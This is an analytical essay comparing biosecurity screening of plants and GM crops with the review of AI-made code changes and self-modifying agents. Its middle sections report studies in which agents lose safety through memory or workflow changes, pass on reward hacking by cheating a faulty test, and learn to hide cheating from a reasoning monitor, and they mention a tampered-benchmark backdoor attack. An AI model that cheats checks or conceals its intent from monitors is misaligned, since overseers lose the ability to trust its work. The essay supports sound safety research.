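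To test the tools that agents write, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive file in the first task, then receive an archive in the second that could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. In slightly over half of these cases, the tool was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks that the new task needed, so reviewing only the tools would have missed nearly half of the failures. The experiment doesn't show whether tools written by people would have done better.

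The workflow experiment is the closest to an indirect effect in ecology. A program spent 20 rounds improving the steps that an agent follows to solve coding problems, and ended up having the agent make three attempts and choose the best. Although this change looks harmless, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The choosing step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious software is usually the most dangerous.

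Most of these experiments measured whether agents would comply with harmful requests. They are good evidence that training for one purpose can unintentionally weaken a safeguard. They are weaker evidence that a self-modifying agent will do damage without being asked, although the medical and customer service cases show that this can happen.

### Effects that took many rounds

Shao and colleagues tested two self-training models every ten steps for 200 steps and found that their safety declined throughout. By contrast, the safety of a customer service agent with a growing memory held steady for more than 50 rounds, then fell sharply by round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, a customer made an unreasonable demand for a refund, the agent paid it, and the customer gave a high rating. From then on, the agent treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

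| Experiment | What changed | When harm appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Model | Gradually over 200 steps |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Memory | Suddenly, by round 60 of 100 |
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Memory | Within three rounds |
| Shao and colleagues, coding workflow | Workflow | Within 20 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues, paper review | Instructions | At the next evaluation |

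*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found the opposite pattern in agents that reuse their experience in a simulated household. Their safety fell sharply in the first steps and then levelled off, and none recovered. In longer runs, safety was still falling after 800 steps.

A saved change has no effect until the agent uses it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that saves to memory the interactions that earned good feedback, and later retrieves those that resemble its new task. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on a mixture of ordinary and malicious tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills to their libraries, 19 later retrieved one, and 15 did harm with it in a new session. The unsafe skills in the other six might still do harm if a suitable task arrived, much as garden figs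 can start to spread by seed once their pollinating wasp arrives.

Testers can find delayed harm sooner in software than in trees, because a hundred rounds can take much less time than one growing season. Running the customer service agent for 100 rounds instead of 50 would have exposed its fault. But extra rounds help only if they include whatever triggers the fault. If every simulated customer had been reasonable, the agent might have run for 1,000 rounds without learning to hand out refunds.

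### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A change to training data can also have effects that nobody could find by reading the data. In an experiment published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on only the numbers it produced. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

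The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two small open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. If so, the danger depends on how people train the student model, and a different method might avoid it. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results in the GPT models.

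In either case, a reviewer who read every number in the training set would have found nothing wrong. To detect the trait, they would have had to test the trained student and think to ask it about cats. The benchmark can also cause distant effects. In a deliberate attack, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) used a tampered benchmark to make self-modifying agents write insecure code on unrelated tasks, and the flaw persisted in later generations.

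### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can pass on bad behaviour without any change to their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

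Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid found that most of this gap came from one sentence telling team members that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated.

After an accepted cheat appeared in the team's shared record, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the spread but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a sensitivity of over 99 per cent, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected code went on to cheat. Unlike a plant refused at quarantine, which stays out of the country, the rejected code stayed in the record, where other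 agents could copy it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the code would stop the spread.

Warnings worked better when they came early. A chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test cut cheating to 20 per cent when the cheat had no label, but the same warning left cheating at 82 per cent when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

The evidence that cheating carries over to new work is mixed. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with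 2 per cent of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Whether cheating carries over therefore seems to depend heavily on what the agent can still see.

The rate of cheating also depends on the model. Four-fifths of the agents in the study used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. By the rule of three, its true rate of cheating could still be about 3.6 per cent, and perhaps higher, because the trials repeated a smaller set of problems.

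### Changes that hid or reduced bad behaviour

People can cause similar side effects when they change a model's training. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read AI agents' written reasoning and could detect when they were cheating on programming tasks. The researchers, not an AI, then made the monitor's verdicts part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Anyone who judged the training by that reasoning would have thought it had worked. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid also cites, found that models can learn to hide cheating even when the penalty applies only to their final actions, and that the habit carries over to new tasks.

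An AI agent that edits training code could make the same mistake, but agents can also make models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

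This is good evidence that AI-made changes can correct faults that can be measured reliably, but improvement on ten measured failures doesn't rule out side effects. To check for side effects, researchers would need to test behaviour the agents were not trying to change, as Weco AI's researchers did when they measured cheating on tasks that were not used to select the agent. They would also need to check that the failures had actually become rarer. In Google's run, a measure based on openly discussed shortcuts would have improved while the model hid more of its shortcuts.

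### From laboratory results to rates in use

These percentages estimate how likely harm is once the conditions for it exist, not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Researchers studying a rare fault usually create those conditions, as Vaid did by giving every agent a faulty test and planting the first cheat in most experiments. Estimating the rate in ordinary use also requires knowing how often the conditions arise there.

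Suppose that agents cheat 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 4 per cent of the time otherwise, as in the team experiment. If one agent in a hundred sees such a cheat, about 5 per cent of agents will cheat. If half see one, 49 per cent will. Both figures assume that every task has a faulty test, and nobody has published how often that is true in companies that use agents.

The choice of model adds more uncertainty. Shao and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. Newer models may resist these effects better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, but they also make more changes and work longer without supervision.

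Laboratory experiments on self-modifying agents can also understate harm. Zhang and colleagues sensibly ran their agents in sealed environments with strict time limits, but this kept the agents away from customers, shared databases and other companies' software. An agent that retried failed requests every second would look like an improvement in such an environment, because the retries could not disrupt a shared system such as payroll.

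## How accurately reviewers judge AI-made changes

An agent's change usually goes through some kind of review before it reaches customers. Automated tests run the program and compare its output with the expected answer. Static-analysis tools may scan the code, and a person or another AI system may read it. Each kind of reviewer is a screen with a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate, but studies seldom report both. Sensitivity is harder to measure because somebody has to find the flaws the reviewer missed.

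### Changes that pass their tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench with human-checked tests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted about a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They also accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

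These figures allow a rough estimate of the tests' accuracy, counting a patch as defective if a maintainer wouldn't merge it. The models produced about 465 usable patches, of which about 200 failed the tests and 265 passed. If half of the passing patches were unacceptable, the tests missed about 130 defective ones. In a separate check of failing patches for 27 problems, the maintainers would have merged a patch for only one, so nearly all the failing patches were defective. The tests therefore caught about 60 per cent of defective patches (their sensitivity) and failed about 5 per cent of acceptable ones (their false-alarm rate), although the second figure depends on the one failing patch that maintainers would have merged.

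A failed test was therefore good evidence that a patch was bad, but a patch that passed was about as likely to be bad as good. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

The maintainers also rejected untidy code, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't measure sensitivity to harm. Tests are probably much less sensitive to delayed harm. For example, if an agent shortens a test log by dropping warnings, the change passes every test until one of those warnings matters.

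Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works equally well. For example, it might require an error message to have exactly the wording the developer used.

### What a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, instead built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and listed the conditions a change must meet. Some conditions are blockers, meaning the maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns points for quality.

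The grading also runs the tests that agents write on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the change can't show that the change works. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it.

One task shows how a change can pass every test and still cause problems later. Every warning in the project was supposed to go through a single new function, which for now prints them to the standard error channel. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly to the channel. The output is the same either way, so tests of the output can't detect the difference. But if a maintainer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning.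 The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker, so the solution failed.

Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81 per cent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Their false positives are wrong solutions that the grading accepts, which in plant screening would be called misses. Elsewhere they apply the same 81 per cent to all grading errors. Because the figure is relative, it doesn't show how many errors remain.

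Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. It adds conditions that an agent should infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, the highest at release, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2.

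A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the share of changes that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as these scores. The tasks are deliberately hard, and Cognition sells a product that competes with some of the models it ranks. Still, the best models clearly fall short of maintainers' standards on much of this work. The problem extends beyond code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

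### Static analysis and human reviewers

Static analysis can catch some flaws that tests miss, because it doesn't have to run the faulty line. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of warnings by hand and confirmed 86 per cent of them, which is a predictive value. They counted a warning as confirmed when two researchers agreed that it described the code correctly, a much weaker standard than showing that the code would do damage.

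The same check gives a "recall", or sensitivity, of 100 per cent, but this figure does not measure how many flaws the tools missed. The researchers sampled only code that the tools had flagged, so the tools had found every real problem in the sample. A quarantine service would also score 100 per cent if it counted only the weeds it had refused. To measure sensitivity, the researchers would have had to search the unflagged code for flaws too.

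METR's 47 merged patches give a false-alarm rate for human reviewers. If every patch was sound, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32 per cent of them. The true rate may be lower, because the maintainers had to review without the usual automated checks and a few of the patches may have had real faults that the original reviewers missed. Many of the rejections were probably over details, since the maintainers rated about 85 per cent of the patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

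The original reviewers miss some faults. In 80 per cent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because closer checking repeatedly found subtle errors in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security flaw in a merged change, and Cognition reported it to the project. These cases can't be used to calculate the reviewers' sensitivity, because Cognition also changed solutions for other reasons and didn't choose its tasks at random.

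The rate of later repairs partly measures how many faulty changes reviewers miss. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, 3.68 per cent of agents' pull requests needed a fix. In plant screening, the equivalent measure is the share of admitted plants that turn out to be weeds. Calculating reviewers' sensitivity, the share of faulty changes they catch, would also require knowing how many faulty changes they stopped.

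### Why OpenAI's reviewer stays quiet

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI and, by October 2025, was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. In the researchers' tests, this helped it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

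The reviewer's designers deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes a similar tradeoff in an earlier critic, from 2024. Users could make it search more aggressively, which found more real bugs but also led it to report more that didn't exist.

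For the newer reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues wrote the value of a comment as:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

A review comment is worth making when its expected net saving is above zero, which means *p* must be greater than (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*). Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the further cost of a false alarm.

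Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes, a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage to concentration and trust, and catching an ordinary bug saves an hour. The reviewer should comment only if it is at least 37.5 per cent sure that the bug is real. If catching the bug would save ten hours, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. A reviewer that is 10 per cent sure that a dropped warning will matter should therefore comment only in the second case.

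A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs may therefore suppress the uncertain warnings that matter most for rare, severe harm. During training, OpenAI uses a different checker designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, since false alarms there don't interrupt anyone. Trębacz and colleagues also let teams adjust the balance between missed mistakes and false alarms for their own code, so a payroll team could ask for more warnings than someone writing a personal notebook.

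The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. Authors changed the code after 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues reasonably treat a change as a sign that the comment was useful, but an author may ignore a correct warning or make an unnecessary edit to satisfy the reviewer. The 46 and 53 per cent figures are closer to a predictive value than to a sensitivity, so they don't show how many flaws the reviewer missed.

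Trębacz and colleagues say, without giving numbers, that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes. They also warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

| Reviewer | What counted as a real defect | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests (METR) | A maintainer wouldn't merge the patch | About 60% | About 5% of acceptable patches |
| Static analysis (Liu and colleagues) | Two researchers judged the warning real | Unknown | 14% of warnings |
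| Maintainers (METR) | None; all 47 merged patches counted as sound | Unknown | 32% of sound patches |
| OpenAI's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | The author changed the code | Unknown | No change after 54% of comments on Codex's work |

The last column mixes two measures. For tests and maintainers, it gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes that were wrongly flagged. For the other two, it gives the share of alarms that were false.

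### Judging research proposals

An AI research agent can also propose what to work on, and a reviewer then has to judge the idea before there is any code to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt confident.

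Models then had to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another human researcher would match it an estimated 77 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent by a stricter method that covered only 50 of the pairs. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Baig and colleagues could barely distinguish even the best model from guessing.

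Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), where two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily score several points under 50 per cent, so this is weak evidence that any model is worse than guessing. But it gives no sign that general progress in AI has improved this kind of judgement.

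Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, getting 69 per cent right. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal that answers the question closely can still be a poor use of a year's work.

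The human figure has weaknesses too. The pairs were chosen for a wide gap in scores, which makes agreement easier, much as testing a plant screen on notorious weeds makes it look good. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had used little computation and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the correct answer in each pair is only an expert opinion.

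Models do much better when they can try their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight AI research problems and let them design successive experiments while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to prove that feedback explains the gap. But OpenAI's reviewer also improved when it could run the code, so a model that can test a change is probably a better reviewer than one that only reads it.

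### How many alarms are true

In Liu and colleagues' repository study, static analysis raised new security warnings in 5,142 of 302,579 AI-written commits, or 1.7 per cent. At that base rate, about 170 of 10,000 such changes would have at least one warning. For now, we can assume that all 170 are actually flawed and the rest are sound.

Suppose a reviewer has the maintainers' false-alarm rate of 32 per cent and catches every flaw, which is a generous assumption. The reviewer would raise 3,316 alarms, of which 170 would be true. By the formula used for plants, the predictive value is about 5 per cent. The table compares this reviewer with one as accurate as METR's benchmark tests and one as accurate as the plant screen in the earlier example.

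| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 10,000 changes | True alarms | True if one flaw in ten does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 3,316 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 5% | 594 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 1,136 | 13% | 1.3% |

The second reviewer misses 68 of the 170 flaws but has by far the highest predictive value. Even a reviewer that caught every flaw would need a false-alarm rate below 1.8 per cent for half its alarms to be true. This supports OpenAI's decision to reduce false alarms first, at least if developers would otherwise stop reading the comments.

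The borrowed rates are only illustrative. METR's maintainers rejected patches for any reason, including style, and its tests would probably catch fewer than 60 per cent of security flaws. The base rate is also uncertain, because static analysis produces some false warnings and misses some flaws.

In OpenAI's own figures, its reviewer's apparent accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a defect. If the reviewer comments on 3,600 of 10,000 pull requests and only 170 of the 10,000 contain a security flaw, fewer than one in 20 of those it comments on can contain one. Yet pull request authors act on nearly half of its comments. These figures are compatible because most useful comments concern ordinary bugs. The comparison is rough because a pull request can contain several commits.

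The last column of the table counts only flaws that cause harm later. Nobody knows what share of flaws do, so the figure of one in ten is an assumption. The most common security warning in Liu and colleagues' data, with 8,677 of the 22,687 cases, is for code that builds a file's location from a variable, which is dangerous only if an outsider can control the variable. Under this stricter definition, the reviewer raises the same alarms as before, but only a tenth as many are true.

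Even that assumes that reviewers catch harmful flaws as often as other flaws. They probably catch a smaller share of the flaws that stay hidden for years, since those have by definition got past the early checks. Using static analysis to define the flaws also leaves out indirect harm. No tool would have given the app that retried every second a security warning, because its code was sound and the damage occurred in the payroll department.

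A low predictive value matters less for code than for plants, because a developer can investigate an alarm and repair the change, while a refused shrub stays out. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the second reviewer's 594 alarms take about 198 hours. Under the one-in-ten assumption, that is about 19 hours for each harmful flaw found. A company would gladly spend that time to prevent a day-long outage. But while 20 minutes may be enough to confirm an undefined name, deciding whether a dropped warning will matter next year may take much longer.

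### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of the flaws, and *ρ* measures how strongly their misses coincide, from 0 to 1, then:

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 per cent of the 170 flaws, or 34. If their mistakes are independent, about 7 flaws get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes, *ρ*, is 0.5, about 20 do. If they always miss the same flaws, all 34 get through, and the second review raises confidence without catching anything new. Testing a hundred beetles in one cage has the same problem, because the beetles share the same conditions and their results are not independent.

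An AI author and an AI reviewer built on the same model could easily make the same mistakes. If the model writes a request without a time limit, on the wrong assumption that a remote server always replies, it will also miss the flaw on review. The flaws left in an agent's finished code are also the ones it missed while writing, so a reviewer built on the same model has to find the flaws it is worst at detecting.

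At OpenAI, the coding agent, Codex, and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems people had already confirmed in the company's code. It found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human-written code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when they gave it less time to think.

Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes. Codex may do different tasks from people, or its bugs may be harder for anyone to find. The test also covered only bugs that people had recognised, so it would exclude any bug that the author, the reviewer and the humans all missed. If an equally capable reviewer from another company checked the same code and had no extra trouble with Codex's bugs, shared blind spots would be the likelier explanation.

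Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer's comments led to changes 46 per cent of the time for Codex's code and 53 per cent for human code. They regard these rates as similar and take this as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much. But the rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they leave out problems it missed because of blind spots it shares with the model that wrote the code. The lower detection of known bugs is therefore more relevant, and it gives companies a reason to have a different model review an agent's work. Models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same public code.

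### What a machine-checked proof covers

A machine-checked proof avoids some of these problems. An engineer states a property that a program should have, and a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies every step. The check doesn't depend on the author's judgement, so it doesn't matter if the same model wrote both the program and the proof.

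For the log-shortening script, the property might be that every line reporting an error in the full log also appears in the short one. A valid proof shows that this holds for every possible log. After 300 runs without a failure on independently chosen logs, the script could still fail on up to 1 per cent of similar logs, by the rule of three.

The engineer had reason to fear that the script would drop warnings, but the property covers only errors, so the proof will still be correct whichever warnings the script drops. A poorly chosen property can be even weaker. If it requires only that every line in the short log comes from the full one, a script that deletes everything satisfies it.

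The proof also has to describe the program that people run. Someone could prove that a program handles all dates correctly by treating time as an unlimited whole number, and the real program could still fail in 2038 because it stores time in a format too small for later dates. A proof about one program doesn't cover the systems around it. Even if an engineer proved that the shopping app always retries a failed request after one second, retries from the million phones would still bring down the payroll system.

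A sound checker has perfect sensitivity as a screen for violations of the stated property. It can still raise false alarms if a team refuses every change without a proof, because a program may have the property even though nobody has managed to prove it.

The choice of property can also bring back the blind spot that the checker removed. An agent that treats warnings as unnecessary in the script will probably leave them out of the property too. A person can often read the property much faster than the program, but still has to notice that it doesn't mention warnings.

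## Rules for release, and which of them suit AI-made changes

An engineer who can't be sure that a shorter test log is safe still has to accept it, reject it, or hold it until somebody finds out more. Biosecurity agencies make the same choice about unfamiliar species. Their rules differ most on what to do when evidence is missing.

### Permitted lists and banned lists

A banned list lets importers bring in anything the government hasn't named, while a permitted list limits them to what it has named. Australia relied on a banned list for plants until a committee reviewed the country's quarantine system in 1996. The committee, which was particularly concerned about garden plants, found that the list did too little to keep out new weeds and recommended a permitted list. Since 1998, the Department of Agriculture has added a new species to the permitted list only if the WRA shows that the species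 is unlikely to become a weed.

This reversed the burden of proof, so a plant that nobody has studied now stays out.

The permitted list had gaps too. It originally named 2,913 whole genera, so a dangerous species could qualify because it belonged to a listed genus. By the end of 2006 the department had replaced each genus with those of its species that already grew in Australia. Some plants on the list are weeds. Under its trade obligations, Australia can't refuse a plant that is already in the country unless a government has listed it as noxious or is trying to eradicate or contain it.

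### What agencies do with unknowns

If assessors can't answer the WRA's minimum number of questions about a plant, the import database lists it as "not permitted entry due to insufficient information", according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessments frequently asked questions*. The department tells the importer what is missing and will reassess the plant if new evidence turns up.

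Assessors also have to ignore a plant's benefits, because Australia's international obligations don't allow a pest assessment to consider them. The officer with the pasture grass can't count its value as cattle feed in a drought. This stops an importer's enthusiasm from lowering the risk score. But the decision rule described earlier depends on both damage and benefit, and the Australian system can allow for benefits only through the choice of cut-offs.

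The US Fish and Wildlife Service screens animals and plants much faster, using only their record abroad and how well the American climate suits them. Its *Standard Operating Procedure* (2024) combines the two as follows.

| Record outside the native range | Climate suits the species | Climate doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Established, with well-documented harm | High risk | Uncertain |
| Established with well-documented lack of harm, or traded heavily for ten years with almost no sign of establishment | Uncertain | Low risk |
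| Established, but with too little evidence about harm | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| No known population | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Six of the eight combinations are "uncertain". A low rating is especially hard to get because it requires both heavy trade, which means millions of organisms, and an unsuitable climate. The climate counts as suitable if as few as 0.2 per cent of the locations that assessors compare are a good match. *Ludwigia ovalis*, an aquarium plant from East Asia, has no documented introductions into the wild and only patchy trade records, so assessors class it as uncertain and would do so whatever the climate. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says it deliberately leans towards this category when the signals conflict. Knowable Magazine reported that about 80 per cent of the species the Service screened were rated uncertain because biologists couldn't find enough published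 data.

An uncertain rating doesn't keep an animal out of the United States. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service advises against using an uncertain species that isn't yet in trade without a deeper assessment, but importers can ignore that advice. To ban the animal, officials must make a case under the Lacey Act of 1900, a process that takes more than four years on average. A Florida water agency asked for a ban on Burmese pythons in 2006, after people collected 23 in the Everglades in 2003 and 95 in 2005. The service imposed the ban in 2012, when the snakes were already well established.

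Australia keeps out an unstudied plant, while an unstudied snake can enter the United States, even if assessors in both countries are equally unsure. Likewise, calling a change to a program "uncertain" doesn't determine whether it runs in the meantime unless someone has already decided how to treat uncertain changes.

APHIS's *Not Authorized Pending Pest Risk Analysis (NAPPRA)* describes a list of plants that importers may not bring into the United States until the agency has analysed the risk. Researchers can still import small quantities under a permit. If an importer asks for an analysis, the agency then admits the plant under general rules, admits it with specific restrictions or continues to prohibit it. But APHIS needs evidence that a plant is a pest, or carries one, before it can list the plant, so it can't use the list to hold back plants whose risks are completely unknown.

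### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops fall between the pasture grass and the script. A new GM crop has no track record elsewhere, but it can set seed and spread like any other plant.

In *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops*, Keese, Robold and colleagues (2013) pointed out that nobody could properly validate the usual methods of assessing GM crops. Regulators had assessed too few of them, and no approved GM plant had clearly done marked harm. Without harmful cases, a tester can't calculate a screen's sensitivity. Keese and colleagues, who worked for Australia's gene technology regulator, proposed borrowing a questionnaire that weed managers use to rank plants already in the country.

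Some researchers have argued that a plant's traits matter more than how it acquired them. A GM crop that poisons insects is new, but many wild plants poison insects too, so a questionnaire based on hundreds of weeds should cover most of the harm any plant can do. The questionnaire covers indirect harm as well, such as sheltering pests or changing how often an area burns.

An assessor answers the questions twice, once for the GM crop and once for its unmodified parent, and looks for answers that are worse for the GM crop. The ratings are broad enough that trivial differences don't change them. For example, a plant's rating changes if it sets seed after one year instead of two, but not if it is an annual that sets seed a week earlier.

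Keese and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical cotton plant that resists insects and tolerates a weedkiller. They compared it with ordinary cotton on farms and in nature reserves, and found five possible concerns. For example, the plant might kill insects that people want to protect in a reserve, but on a farm it would kill few that farmers don't already spray. When they were unsure whether a rating would get worse, they assumed it would and kept the concern for further investigation.

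Their evidence that weed assessment is accurate is weaker than it looks. They reported that assessors correctly rejected 99 per cent of major invaders and correctly accepted 90 per cent of harmless plants, well above Gordon's averages of 90 and 70 per cent. But the higher figures leave out every plant that assessors held for more evidence, and any screen can improve its score by holding the hard cases. The figures also come from the WRA, which screens plants at the border, while the researchers were proposing a different questionnaire.

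Their method produces an early list of concerns, and somebody then has to work out how likely and how serious each one is. They didn't claim it could replace a full assessment. It can't assess genes that move from a crop into unrelated organisms such as bacteria.

The comparison with a parent suits AI-made changes well, because nearly every change starts from an existing version. An engineer can ask the same questions about the old and new versions of a script: what the agent can no longer see, which other systems the script touches, and what happens if it fails. Many of the traits are also familiar. Programmers were writing excessive retries and storing dates badly long before AI systems did, so engineers could base the questions on past outages. They have much less experience with agents that edit their own memory.

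The method can miss harm that builds up over a long series of small changes. If each new version of the script drops 1 per cent of the warnings that the previous one kept, no version looks much worse than its parent, but after 100 versions only 37 per cent are left. To catch this, engineers would also have to compare each version with a fixed baseline.

### Watching a release and ending it

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), GM organisms should reach the environment "step by step". Developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the previous step suggests it is safe to continue. The first consent to sell a product lasts at most ten years, and a company that wants to use the organism for a new purpose must apply again. If new information about the risks appears during a trial, the authorities can change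 its conditions, suspend it or end it.

Developers must also submit a monitoring plan. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 October 2002 establishing guidance notes supplementing Annex VII* (2002) divides the plan into two parts. One is for harms that the assessment identified. If a crop makes its own insecticide, for instance, researchers might check whether insects are becoming resistant. The other, general surveillance, is for harms that nobody predicted. It runs for longer, may cover a wider area, and can use routine observations by farmers, vets and conservationists.

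Monitoring should last long enough for the expected delay, which could mean days or months for microbes that clean up pollution and years for some crops. Under the guidance, planners should also consider monitoring after the consent ends if the organism might persist. They need a baseline, from measurements before the release or from similar places without the GM organism, to tell whether the organism caused a change.

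These rules are sensible but weakest in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The directive says only that "means should be sought" to retrieve an organism that turns out to be dangerous. Lawmakers may not have been able to honestly promise more, since people rarely eradicate an established plant.

### Choosing a default for AI-made changes

If engineers applied the American categories to code, every AI-made change would fall into the bottom row of the table, as uncertain, because nobody has run it anywhere else. If they then followed the Australian rule for uncertain plants, they would refuse every change.

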